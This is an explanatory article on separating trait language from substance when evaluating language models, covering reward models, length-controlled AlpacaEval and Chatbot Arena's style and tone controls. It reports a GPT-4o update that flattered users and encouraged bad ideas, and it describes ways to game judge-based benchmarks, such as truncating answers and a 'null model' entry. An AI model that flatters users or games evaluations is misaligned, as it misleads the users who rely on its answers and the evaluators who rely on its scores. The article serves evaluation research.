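# Style-controlled and counterfactual-rewrite evaluation for separating trait language from substance

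## What trait language is and how it comes to be rewarded

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn much of their manner from comparisons between answers. A person or another model reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and developers use many of these picks to rank and train models. The reader may pick an answer because it is right or because it sounds modest, but the recorded pick is the same either way. Style-controlled evaluation and counterfactual-rewrite evaluation are methods for telling these cases apart.

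Suppose a user asks whether a trailer with a 750-kilogram limit can carry a cubic metre of dry sand. Answer A reads: "I may be wrong about this, as I often am. A cubic metre of dry sand weighs 600 kilograms, so the trailer will carry it." Answer B reads: "No. Dry sand weighs about 1,600 kilograms per cubic metre, more than twice the limit. That weight varies with grain and moisture, so it is the figure to check. You can fill a ten-litre bucket, weigh the sand and multiply by 100."

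Answer A sounds humble, but following it would break the trailer. Its opening sentence is trait language, meaning wording that displays a trait, whatever the rest of the response does. A phrase such as "I may be wrong" is also a trait marker, a word or phrase that a researcher can count as a sign of the trait. A would score well above B on humility if a researcher counted such phrases. Substance is what a response asserts, gets right or does, as distinct from its wording and layout. B is better on substance because its figure is right and it tells the user which number to doubt and how to test it. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, lists both "expressing uncertainty" and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves among the ways to limit harm from a model's errors. Answer A offers a version of the first but doesn't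 give the user that information.

A researcher who does not trust wording at all can use a choice-based measure, which infers the trait from what the model chooses or does in a task. For example, before the model answers the sand question, the researcher can let it either commit to a figure at once or use a step to look up the density, and then count how often it looks the density up when its unaided figure would have been wrong.

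Developers now train for traits on purpose, so the distinction matters in practice. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small open models to take on 11 personas, including a loving one, a poetic one and a timid, over-apologetic one. When a user asked where to buy steroids, every version of one model declined to help, but the loving version gently suggested healthier approaches and the poetic one wrote of rivers carving stone. Maiya and colleagues describe the training as changing manner more than content. To measure the result, they told each model to adopt one of two traits without naming its choice. A judge model (a language model that scores or compares responses) then read 25,000 responses and guessed which trait each had adopted. Because the model chooses only a manner and the judge infers that choice from the wording, an answer like A could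 still pass for humble.

### From picks to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on training models from preferences, describes how those preferences are usually collected. An annotator compares two responses on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and developers commonly reduce the rating to a simple win for one response. The winner only has to be preferred to the other response, and both may be wrong.

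*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website that collects preferences from the public. Anyone can type a question, read answers from two models and vote before learning the models' names. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users. Its designers chose pairwise votes because they saw no easy way to hold so many people to one grading standard. A vote therefore doesn't record the voter's reason. The votes are combined into a ranking of models, called a preference leaderboard.

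Judge models can do the same work without human annotators. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes how the company trained traits such as curiosity into Claude 3. The model wrote several responses to a message and ranked them by how well they fitted a list of traits, and a further model learned from those rankings. Human researchers closely checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour. But a judge that ranks answers by their fit with a trait can use only the text, so answer A could rank well if the trait were humility.

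To turn picks into numbers, both leaderboards and training mostly rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every competitor a strength score and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = logistic(strength of A − strength of B), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If A has strength 1.2 and B has 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and A should win about 69% of the time. Equal strengths give 50%. Adding the same constant to both strengths doesn't change the difference, so the scale has no natural zero, and Chiang and colleagues set one model's strength to zero. On a leaderboard the competitors are models, and fitting finds the strengths that best account for all the votes.

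In training, the competitors are single responses. A reward model is a language model that developers have adapted to give each response a number, and Lambert sets out how it learns. For each pair it scores the chosen and the rejected response, and the training procedure charges a penalty:

penalty = −log(logistic(score of chosen − score of rejected))

With the same two scores, 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B, the penalty is about 0.37 if the annotator chose A and about 1.17 if the annotator chose B. In the second case, training adjusts the reward model to raise B's score and lower A's. Over many pairs, the scores come to predict annotators' choices. The penalty doesn't depend on why an annotator chose an answer, so humble phrases can earn reward if answers containing them win more often. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) note in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, in a footnote to their analysis of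 seven preference datasets, that a model can learn a feature even if it doesn't cause people's choices.

The reward model then stands in for the annotators. Developers can have a model write many candidate responses and keep the one with the highest score, or they can train the model to write responses that score higher. Both methods increase whatever the reward tracks. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this link directly by editing the last layer of existing reward models, which turns an internal representation into a score, so that the score depended less on attributes such as length and confidence. The study then used the original and edited versions of one reward model to select responses from two small language models and to train them. The edited reward produced less padding and less sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing too readily), while judged quality stayed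 about the same. Since the reward was what differed, some of the padding and sycophancy must have come from it. The evaluator was a judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, so its own biases also affect those results.

The effect also appears in products. In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update tuned on users' thumbs-up ratings. Lambert recounts in *An Introduction to Character Training* that the model flattered users about everything and encouraged bad ideas, and that the company withdrew the update within days. Neither OpenAI's offline evaluations nor its trials with live users had caught the problem. An OpenAI reward for playful language caused a smaller problem by favouring words for creatures.

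Answer A will not necessarily beat answer B, because answers with humble phrases often lose. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran the closest real test to the sand example. They put an expression of doubt, along the lines of "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…", in front of answers to knowledge and reasoning questions, and tested five reward models on them. All five preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer with the doubt in front. When the correct answer carried the doubt, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average.

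Some human preference data shows the same pattern. Movva and colleagues found that in HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset, responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected won about 14 percentage points less often than direct ones, with length held constant. That feature combines honest doubt with dodging the question, and the raters may have objected only to the dodging. Judge models in a hiring test were harsher still. According to *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B gave a score of 1 to a job candidate who said of feedback, "I try to take it constructively". Its stated reason was a lack of detail, which is a criticism of substance, but the tentative phrasing may have prompted it.

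So a trait marker can raise or lower the score even when the facts stay the same, and the direction probably depends on what the judge has been told to look for.

### Confounders, mediators and counterfactuals

Across a large collection of votes, answers containing "I may be wrong" might win more often than answers without it because raters like the phrase. They might also win because one carefully trained model uses the phrase a lot and gets its figures right, in which case raters would be rewarding accuracy. The identity of the model would then be a confounder, because it influences both the use of the phrase and the judgment, and so creates a misleading association between them. Movva and colleagues concede that their own estimates have this limit. They control for length, but cannot be sure that the features they find cause anyone's preference.

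A mediator, a variable through which a cause has its effect, looks similar to a confounder in the data but calls for the opposite treatment. Answer B has 40 words to A's 25, and the sentence about the bucket accounts for more than the whole difference. If raters favour B partly because its length makes it look thorough, then some of the effect of B's good habit of telling people how to check comes through length, and length is a mediator. An analyst who compares only answers of equal length will remove part of the habit's effect and underestimate it. But if the question is what the phrase "I may be wrong" does, and models that use it also write longer answers for other reasons, length is a confounder and the analyst should control for it. The analyst can't tell which it is from the numbers alone and has to make an assumption about what causes what.

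To measure the effect of answer A's opening sentence, we would need to know what score A would have received without it, with everything else the same. Nobody can observe this for a vote that has already happened, but we can write the missing version and have it scored. A counterfactual rewrite is a version of a response that differs in one attribute and is meant to be the same in every other. Making one for A is easy because it only requires deleting the ten-word opening sentence.

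Most traits are harder to separate from substance. *Style over Substance?* (2026), which examines language models as reviewers of scientific papers, instructs the rewriting model to keep every claim, number and citation and roughly the same length, but to use more hedging and weaker verbs of certainty. In the sand example, this might change "weighs 600 kilograms" to "may weigh 600 kilograms". The number is the same, but a user who reads "may" might stop and check. A rewriting model can also make off-target changes, which are unintended differences such as corrected typing errors, and the judge may then reward those.

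Researchers use four kinds of test to separate trait language from substance. Regression adds style features (measurable surface properties such as length, number of headings or tone) to the Bradley–Terry model and estimates scores with those features held equal. This is called style control, and the Arena has adopted it for its leaderboard. Matched comparison finds existing responses that differ mainly in the attribute of interest. Rewriting changes one attribute of a response and scores it again. Comparison with choices checks a model's trait language against the decisions it makes.

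### Whether style is part of quality

All four tests depend on separating style from substance, and people who work on preference training disagree about how far that is possible. Lambert argues that style is "intertwined with what the information is" and has value of its own, in reply to critics who used to dismiss such training as "just style transfer". His textbook shows one model's answers to the same question before and after preference training. The first is four paragraphs of prose. The second is much longer and puts similar information in numbered and bulleted lists under bold headings. Lambert grants that longer answers can seem more trustworthy to people who judge them quickly, and that many models have been trained too far in this direction. But he also points to Starling Beta, a 2024 model that rose ten places on the Arena, whose answers grew longer under such training in a way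 he thinks helped the people rating them.

Answer B is a small example in support of his side. It opens with "No." Moving that word to the end would change none of the answer's claims, but it would make the answer a little less helpful to a person standing at a builder's yard. A kind tone can matter in the same way to someone who asks about a diagnosis.

How much any of this should count is partly a matter of taste. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 judge models compare pairs of responses overall and then on 87 separate attributes. After two judges with a severe position bias were excluded, the remaining 19 agreed on which response had more of a given attribute 85.9% of the time even where they picked different winners. For example, they split 8 to 11 on two home-workout answers, although all 19 found the same one more specific. They disagreed largely because they weighted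 the attributes differently. One judge, Gemma-3-27B, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. But some judges were also getting facts wrong, since agreement on factual accuracy was only 64.2% where they picked different winners.

Fein and colleagues propose a narrower standard, that length should never lead a reward model to score a wrong answer above a right one. The model may still favour some lengths over others, so the standard doesn't require deciding how much style should count. Attempts to remove a preference for style can also violate this standard. Several newer reward models, whose makers had curated the training data against wordiness, penalised long correct answers so heavily that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer higher.

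The same authors think a reward model should rank a wrong answer with a hedge above the same wrong answer without one. By that standard, "I may be wrong" has some value in answer A of the sand example, where it is true. Whether it helps the user depends on when the model says it. The phrase is a useful warning if the model says it mostly when it is mistaken, but if the model opens every answer with it, readers can't use it to tell good figures from bad ones. A single answer doesn't show which of these the model does.

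## Length control in AlpacaEval

The regression method began with length, the easiest style feature to count. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) estimated what a model's score on an existing benchmark would have been if its answers had been as long as its opponent's. They used judgments the benchmark had already collected, without rewriting any answers.

AlpacaEval consists of 805 instructions, most of them simple requests. The tested model and a fixed baseline model each answer every instruction. In version 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, is both the baseline and the judge. The judge reads the two answers in random order and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, as a percentage, so the baseline scores 50% against itself. According to AlpacaEval's documentation,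 a run took under three minutes and cost less than $10, so developers could afford to repeat it many times while training a model.

AlpacaEval's designers did not correct for length at first, because people and the judge had a similar preference for longer answers. When one answer was more than 30 characters longer than the other, the crowd workers who supplied AlpacaEval's human data picked the longer one 64% of the time, and the original GPT-4 judge did so 68% of the time. A rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the majority of annotators in 62.2% of cases, not far below a single annotator's 65.7%. But Dubois and colleagues write that once AlpacaEval had become a public leaderboard, it turned out that models could exploit the judge's biases in ways that probably wouldn't work on people.

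### The regression

The method fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

P(judge prefers m) = logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh((length of m's answer − length of b's answer) / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x ]

Here m is the tested model, b the baseline and x the instruction. The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is a difference in strength, as in the Bradley–Terry model. In the length term, φ measures how strongly the preference for m is associated with the length of its answers, and s is the standard deviation of the length differences. In the instruction term, γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and the ψ values let a model's advantage vary with that difficulty.

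For example, suppose a hypothetical model has a model term of −0.4, the instruction term is zero, and φ is 0.8. The model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, so the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61. The terms sum to about 0.21, which gives a win probability of about 55%. If we set the length difference to zero, only the −0.4 is left, so the win probability falls to about 40% and the baseline becomes the likely winner.

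The tanh function is nearly a straight line around zero and levels off at 1 and −1. In the example, a second standard deviation of extra length would raise the probability only from 55% to 59%, and no amount of extra length could raise it above 60%. Dubois and colleagues chose this shape because they expected strongly diminishing returns from extra length. It also keeps the win rate symmetric. If the two models swap places, every term changes sign and 55% becomes 45%.

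The length-controlled win rate applies the same step to all 805 instructions and averages the results:

controlled win rate = 100 × average over x of logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x ]

The difficulty values come from one regression across all the models on the leaderboard. The other coefficients come from a separate regression for each model, so adding a model doesn't change the other models' scores.

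### Gaming the score

To see how easily a developer could move the score, Dubois and colleagues told several models either to "answer with as much detail as possible" or to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information. Each table cell gives the raw win rate in percent, followed by the length-controlled win rate.

| Model | Concise | Standard | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
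| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |

Adding one sentence to the prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's raw score by 14 points but its length-controlled score by less than 2. The results are less clear for weaker models. Claude 2.1's score still varied by 12 points across the prompts, down from 15, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's range grew slightly. However, the controlled win rates are higher overall, and the spread relative to their level fell from 25% to 10% on average. Some of the remaining variation may reflect real differences in quality, since a model that tries to be brief can omit something the user needed.

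Length control also reordered the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters against the baseline's 2,049, rose from a 15.8% win rate to 30.2% and gained 20 places. A Snorkel model built on the open model Mistral, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. Open models trained on preferences lost the most, as we'd expect if their developers had been tuning them, knowingly or not, to the judge's bias toward longer answers.

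Correcting for length gives developers a new way to game the score. Suppose a developer cuts every answer to a few characters, except those that already do well at about the baseline's length. The judge rejects nearly all the shortened answers, and the regression attributes those losses to their length. It therefore predicts that the model would win almost every comparison at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4 answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. To limit this, they added regularisation, a penalty on large values of φ, so that the fit explains losses by the model term first and uses length only for what is left over. This lowered the controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

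### What the length term takes away

Dubois and colleagues treat length as an undesirable mediator, and designed the controlled win rate to keep the model's direct effect and discard the part that goes through length. But the regression measures length only by character count, so it can't distinguish useful additions from worthless ones. If a model wins more often when it adds something useful, such as the bucket test in the sand example, φ rises and the controlled win rate excludes part of that gain.

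The formula also uses a single φ for all of a model's answers, although some questions need long answers and others don't. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) looked at what uniform suppression of length does to reward models. An ordinary reward model matched human choices on a question-answering dataset 62.2% of the time. Two established methods for removing length bias lowered this to 59.1% and 57.9%, while a version that learned from each question how much length should count reached 63.2%. The gain over the ordinary model is small, and the test uses human choices as the standard, so it rewards any length bias the annotators had. Still, the drop under the two established methods is hard to explain unless length was associated with something people wanted, or at least thought they wanted.

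In *JudgmentBench* (2026), an experiment with human judges, the output designed to be excellent was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons. When the researchers regenerated outputs with the lengths inverted, the excellent outputs' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Averaged over the two conditions, the excellent outputs win 57% of the time, which leaves only about a third of their original 20-point advantage over an even split. The other two thirds should not be called bias, because the researchers warn that the longer outputs may have contained more useful analysis, and that shortening a good answer or lengthening a poor one may have changed its quality.

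The same doubt applies to ordinary training research. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences did poorly on AlpacaEval 2, and suggests that the length correction is the likely reason. The model's answers were about 200 characters longer than those of a rival trained on a simpler signal, and the score doesn't show whether the extra text was padding.

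### AdapAlpaca

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that length is only a surface feature of what judges respond to. They split the quality behind a win rate into desirability and information mass. Desirability is the probability that a judge will accept the answer, and it depends on properties such as correctness, consistency and toxicity but not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the answer a reader couldn't have predicted from the question.

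In one test, Hu and colleagues pasted GPT-4's answer three times in a row, which added length but no information. The result lost to the single copy more often than it won. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. When GPT-4 wrote more detailed answers without these defects, they beat its normal answers, which in turn beat its concise ones. The experiments make it implausible that length alone wins comparisons, but they don't establish Hu and colleagues' assumption that quality is the sum of the two parts.

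Hu and colleagues' alternative to the regression, AdapAlpaca, matches answer lengths before judging. GPT-4 wrote baseline answers to the instructions in five length bands, from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000 words. Each tested answer is then compared with the baseline answer from its own band. Hu and colleagues used this to examine direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. This training had raised the largest TÜLU 2 model's raw AlpacaEval win rate by 8.3 points and made its answers almost 50% longer. Against baselines of matched length, the gain was 7.0 points, so most of it was not due to length. For the smallest model, the gain fell from 4.7 points to 3.2.

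Hu and colleagues also asked people to judge the answers GPT-4 gave under three prompts, and concluded that the length-controlled win rate differs greatly from human preference. The "quality enhancement" prompt asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers. All figures are win rates in percent.

| Prompt | People, original pairs | Controlled win rate | People, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
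| Concise | 10.8 | 35.2 | 29.6 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 54.1 | 56.0 |
| Quality enhancement | 66.7 | 49.4 | 58.9 |

They compare the first two columns of figures, where the gaps are 24, 7 and 17 points. But the lengths in those original pairs were unequal, and the controlled rate estimates what would happen if they were equal. It is fairer to compare the controlled rate with the votes on matched pairs, where the gaps shrink to about 6, 2 and 10 points. Even this comparison isn't exact, because AdapAlpaca changes the baseline's length and the regression estimates the effect of changing the tested model's. Still, the 10-point gap suggests that the regression removed some of what made the enhanced answers better.

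AdapAlpaca's win rates were within about a point of those from human votes on the same matched pairs. This is useful evidence that the judge agrees with people about those pairs, but it doesn't show that matching removed the right part of the length effect. If longer answers win because they hold more information, as Hu and colleagues argue, then giving the opponent a similar length cancels that advantage. The mediator objection therefore applies to AdapAlpaca as well. The matching is also coarse, since a 40-word answer can be paired with a 190-word one, which may partly explain why concise answers still lost. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting a baseline answer to a set length may alter its quality, and that GPT-4 serves as both baseline and judge.

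### The Arena as a standard

The main evidence that length control improved AlpacaEval is that its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across the 38 models on both leaderboards. Simpler corrections raised it less, to 0.95 when averaging separately over longer and shorter answers and to 0.96 when dividing the win rate by a function of length. The raw correlation already left little room to improve, and with 38 models the gain isn't firmly established (a bootstrap test gave p = 0.07).

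Arena voters also favour length. *Does style matter?* (2024), from LMSYS, the group that ran the Arena, showed that the Arena's ranking changed after controlling for length and formatting. Removing the effect of length from AlpacaEval still brought its ranking closer to the Arena's, probably because the raw ranking had favoured length more than Arena voters do. Developers may have caused this by tuning models to AlpacaEval. The higher correlation is good evidence that AlpacaEval had given length too much weight, but it can't show that the right weight is zero, because Arena voters also give length some weight.

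Dubois and colleagues call the Arena a "silver standard" and say that its voters may attend to surface features more than to facts. AlpacaEval's maintainers suspect that the length preference in their human data came from how they collected it, and the AlpacaEval leaderboard page says it is unclear whether wordier answers are more useful. Agreement with the Arena is a fair test of whether a cheap benchmark can predict an expensive one, but a weak test of whether the benchmark separates style from substance. Independent checks of what the answers get right would test that better.

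### Since 2024

AlpacaEval is now mostly a historical benchmark. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software vendor's glossary page, the official leaderboard was last updated on December 27, 2024. Its top entry, with a controlled win rate of 86.5%, is an adversarial "null model" submitted to show that the benchmark can be gamed. The original judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, is also gone, though OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives its shutdown date as both March 26, 2026 and October 23, 2026. The toolkit has offered GPT-4.1 as a judge since August 2025, but scores from a different judge aren't comparable with the published ones. Researchers were still reporting controlled win rates in 2026, for example in *SP^2DPO*, a paper on preference training.

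The choice of judge matters even when length is controlled. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) re-checked published AlpacaEval claims in two ways: on pairs whose lengths were within 25% of each other, and with a logistic adjustment to zero length difference. In at least one case, the winning model depended on the judge and the adjustment method. The paper also notes that length control changes only the aggregate score. It leaves individual verdicts unchanged, so it can't identify which wins were due to length.

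The regression has stayed in use longer than the leaderboard. Arena-Hard-v2, another benchmark with a judge model, includes a length feature in its Bradley–Terry scoring. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) used this scoring to check that a new training method still beat two rival ways of controlling length. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) applied the AlpacaEval formula to translations, where controlling for length changed the win rate by only one or two points. A small change is expected because translations of the same text tend to have similar lengths.

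Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to reward models in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*. They estimate the average reward at each length and subtract it, which raised accuracy on a standard test by an average of 3.1 points across 33 reward models. Their main stated assumption is that true quality doesn't depend on length. Where longer answers are better, the subtraction removes reward for quality along with the bias. In later rewriting experiments, naive estimates overstated length bias in reward models.

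Dubois and colleagues note that the regression can also control for other biases, such as a judge's preference for lists, by adding terms for them. In August 2024, LMSYS did this with human votes, controlling for both length and formatting in the Arena's regression.

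## Style and tone control in Chatbot Arena

By August 2024, Arena followers were asking why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked so high, and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than their reputation suggested. One possibility was that voters liked how GPT-4o-mini's answers looked. To test this, LMSYS added four style features to the regression behind the leaderboard: an answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages in it. Models write the last three in Markdown, a simple markup that the site displays as formatted text.

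### The regression

Style control adds a term for each feature to the Arena's Bradley–Terry model:

P(left answer wins) = logistic[ (β_left − β_right) + γ_length × z_length + γ_lists × z_lists + γ_headers × z_headers + γ_bold × z_bold ]

Here β is a model's strength, each z measures how much more of a feature the left answer has, and each γ measures how strongly votes go with that feature. The features all have the same form:

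z_length = normalise[ (tokens_left − tokens_right) / (tokens_left + tokens_right) ]

z_lists = normalise[ (lists_left − lists_right) / (lists_left + lists_right) ]

z_headers = normalise[ (headers_left − headers_right) / (headers_left + headers_right) ]

z_bold = normalise[ (bold_left − bold_right) / (bold_left + bold_right) ]

Dividing by the sum scales the difference to the size of the answers. A 20-token gap gives a ratio of about 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. The ratio is cruder for formatting, because if the right-hand answer has no lists, the ratio is 1 whether the left-hand answer has one list or ten.

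LMSYS's post doesn't define "normalise", which usually means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. That reading fits LMSYS's comparison of the coefficients with each other, which makes sense only if the features are on a common scale.

The regression estimates the strengths and the γ values together. AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient for each tested model, but the Arena uses a single one for all models. The controlled ranking sorts models by their β values, which gives the order the regression predicts for answers of equal length and formatting.

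LMSYS fitted the regression with both kinds of control and with each alone:

| Controls included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If two equally strong models give answers with the same formatting, but one answer is a standard deviation longer, its chance of winning is logistic(0.249), or about 56%, instead of 50%. The size of that length difference depends on the data. If the standard deviation of the length ratio were 0.25, for example, it would be the difference between 500 and 300 tokens. An answer one standard deviation ahead on all four features would win about 58% of the time, so formatting adds less than two percentage points to the effect of length.

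The same coefficient, 0.249, equals about 43 rating points if Chatbot Arena's scores keep to the chess scale they imitate, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. One unit in the regression is then 400 / ln(10), or about 174 points. Arena, the company that now runs the site, describes the conversion more loosely, as multiplying the coefficients by 400 and adding 1000. Multiplying 0.249 by 400 would give about 100 points instead.

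The coefficient for lists is more than three times as large when length is left out, because answers with more lists also tend to be longer, so the coefficient then includes part of the effect of length. In an ordinary linear regression, the coefficient for lists without length exactly equals its coefficient with length, plus the length coefficient times the amount by which length rises with lists. Logistic regression follows this only approximately. On that basis, the rise from 0.031 to 0.111 would mean that an answer with one standard deviation more lists was about a third of a standard deviation longer, other things equal. The length coefficient changes much less, falling from 0.267 to 0.249 when formatting is added.

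### Changes in rank

Five models tied for sixth place on the ordinary leaderboard, but with style control their ranks ranged from fourth to eighteenth. The table shows their ranks under each version of the control. It also includes Claude 3 Opus, which rose six places.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
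| Gemini 1.5 Flash (August 2024 test version) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The top ranks barely changed, and the version of GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT stayed first throughout. On the Arena's harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh and Grok-2-mini fell from fifth to thirteenth. Llama 3.1 405B gained only one place on hard prompts and none overall, although LMSYS's summary lists it among the models that "rise substantially".

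Controlling for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus by eight places, while controlling for length alone moved it by only two, even though length has by far the largest coefficient. This is possible because the correction to a model's score depends on both the coefficient and how far the model's answers differ from its opponents'. Opus probably wrote answers of fairly ordinary length with little formatting, so it gained most from the formatting control. The formatting coefficients are also inflated in the formatting-only version because they include part of the effect of length.

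The new ranking matched what many users already believed about GPT-4o-mini and Claude, which makes it plausible. But LMSYS did not compare it with any separate measure of whether the answers were correct.

### From layout to tone

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added controls for the number of emoji and the tone of each answer. These are closer to trait language than a count of headers, which has little to do with a model's character. The researchers had noticed that newer models on the Arena seemed more emotionally expressive, and wanted to know whether this was helping the models' rankings.

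A program can't count tone the way it counts emoji, so Chen and colleagues used a judge model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They gave it each full conversation and told it to classify only the chatbot's tone, regardless of how cheerful or gloomy the subject was. The judge chose one of five labels for the whole conversation. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic or encouraging, "neutral" meant calm and factual, and "very negative" covered anger, sarcasm and strong dismissiveness.

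For each tone, the next table gives the coefficient with and without controls for length and formatting, and how often answers with that tone beat neutral ones.

| Tone | Coefficient, all controls | Coefficient, tone and emoji only | Wins against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 | 64% |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 | 59% |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 | – |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 | 36% |
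| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 | 54% |

Length remained far more important, with a coefficient of 0.238, close to its 2024 value. Emoji had almost no association with winning once the regression included tone (−0.004). In the controlled ranking, Claude 3.7 moved up, while Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which are more expressive, moved down.

The 64% win rate for very positive answers suggests a much stronger preference for enthusiasm than the regression does. The coefficients as reported put very positive answers 0.054 above neutral ones, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to only about 51.4%. The post doesn't explain how the labels were scaled, and if they were standardised, the real effect would be somewhat larger. But scaling is unlikely to account for the whole difference, because a 64% win rate corresponds to a gap of 0.56, about ten times as large.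 The win rates compare all very positive answers with all neutral ones, regardless of model or length. If newer models are both better and more cheerful, as the motivation for the study suggests, their cheerful answers will win often even if voters don't care about cheerfulness.

The tone coefficients also shrink when length and formatting are added, as the coefficient for lists did. Some of the apparent reward for warmth was a reward for longer or better-formatted answers that were also warm.

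Very negative answers are an exception to the general pattern. They lose to both kinds of positive answer, but they beat neutral answers 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this is because some users ask for negativity, with requests such as "Roast me", which real insults satisfy and a slightly dismissive answer probably doesn't. This is a sensible explanation, but they don't test it by separating out such requests.

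If this explanation is right, the label measures substance in these cases, because following the instruction required a harsh tone. The judge was told to ignore the user's messages, so its labels don't distinguish a requested roast from an unwanted insult. A single coefficient for "very negative" averages over the two, which may be why it is close to zero.

The labels have other weaknesses as a measure of traits. Chen and colleagues report no comparison between Gemini's labels and human ones, and random labelling errors would tend to make the tone coefficients too small and leave part of the effect of tone uncontrolled. The scale also covers only one dimension, roughly from hostile to enthusiastic, so it doesn't capture the "I may be wrong" in the sand example. A judge would probably call both answers neutral, and the controlled scores would treat them as having the same style apart from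 length.

That omission probably matters, because hedging seems to affect votes. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) analysed Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 with methods economists use to study demand for products. Voters preferred positive answers to neutral ones, in line with the Arena's own result, and strongly disliked negative or tentative ones. A model may therefore lose votes for hedging a lot, and neither version of the Arena's control would correct for that.

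### What the controls leave out

Leaving length out of the regression distorted the coefficient for lists, because length and lists are correlated. LMSYS could fix this by adding length, which is easy to count, but it could not add the quality of each answer because the votes were its only measure of quality. Quality is therefore an unobserved confounder. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question where the model writes out its steps, which makes the answer both longer and more likely to be right.

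Suppose a model gets 90% of arithmetic questions right when it shows its working in 300 tokens, and 60% of similar questions right when it answers in 100 tokens without the working. Voters who care only about correctness will still choose the long answers more often. The regression will therefore give length a positive coefficient, and a model that always shows its working will lose rating points even though the working made it more accurate. More votes would make the coefficient more precise but wouldn't remove this bias.

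The regression could also underestimate how much voters like length for its own sake, because models may ramble when they don't know the answer, which would make long answers worse than average. Chen and colleagues raise the same general caveat about tone, since positive answers may also be better.

The Arena's regression controls for one important confounder by giving every model its own strength term, so a model that is both better and wordier than the rest doesn't by itself create a length effect. The regression estimates the length coefficient from battles where the gap in length is larger or smaller than usual for those two models. Variation in quality between answers by the same model remains a confounder.

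Andy Liu (2026) gives some idea of how much the strength terms matter. In a personal analysis of 98,000 Arena battles, Liu predicted the winner from 11 surface features, including word count, and left out which models had written the answers. The coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14 when Liu looked only at models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. Much of the apparent preference for long answers had come from stronger models writing more. (These coefficients use different features, so they aren't comparable with the Arena's 0.249.)

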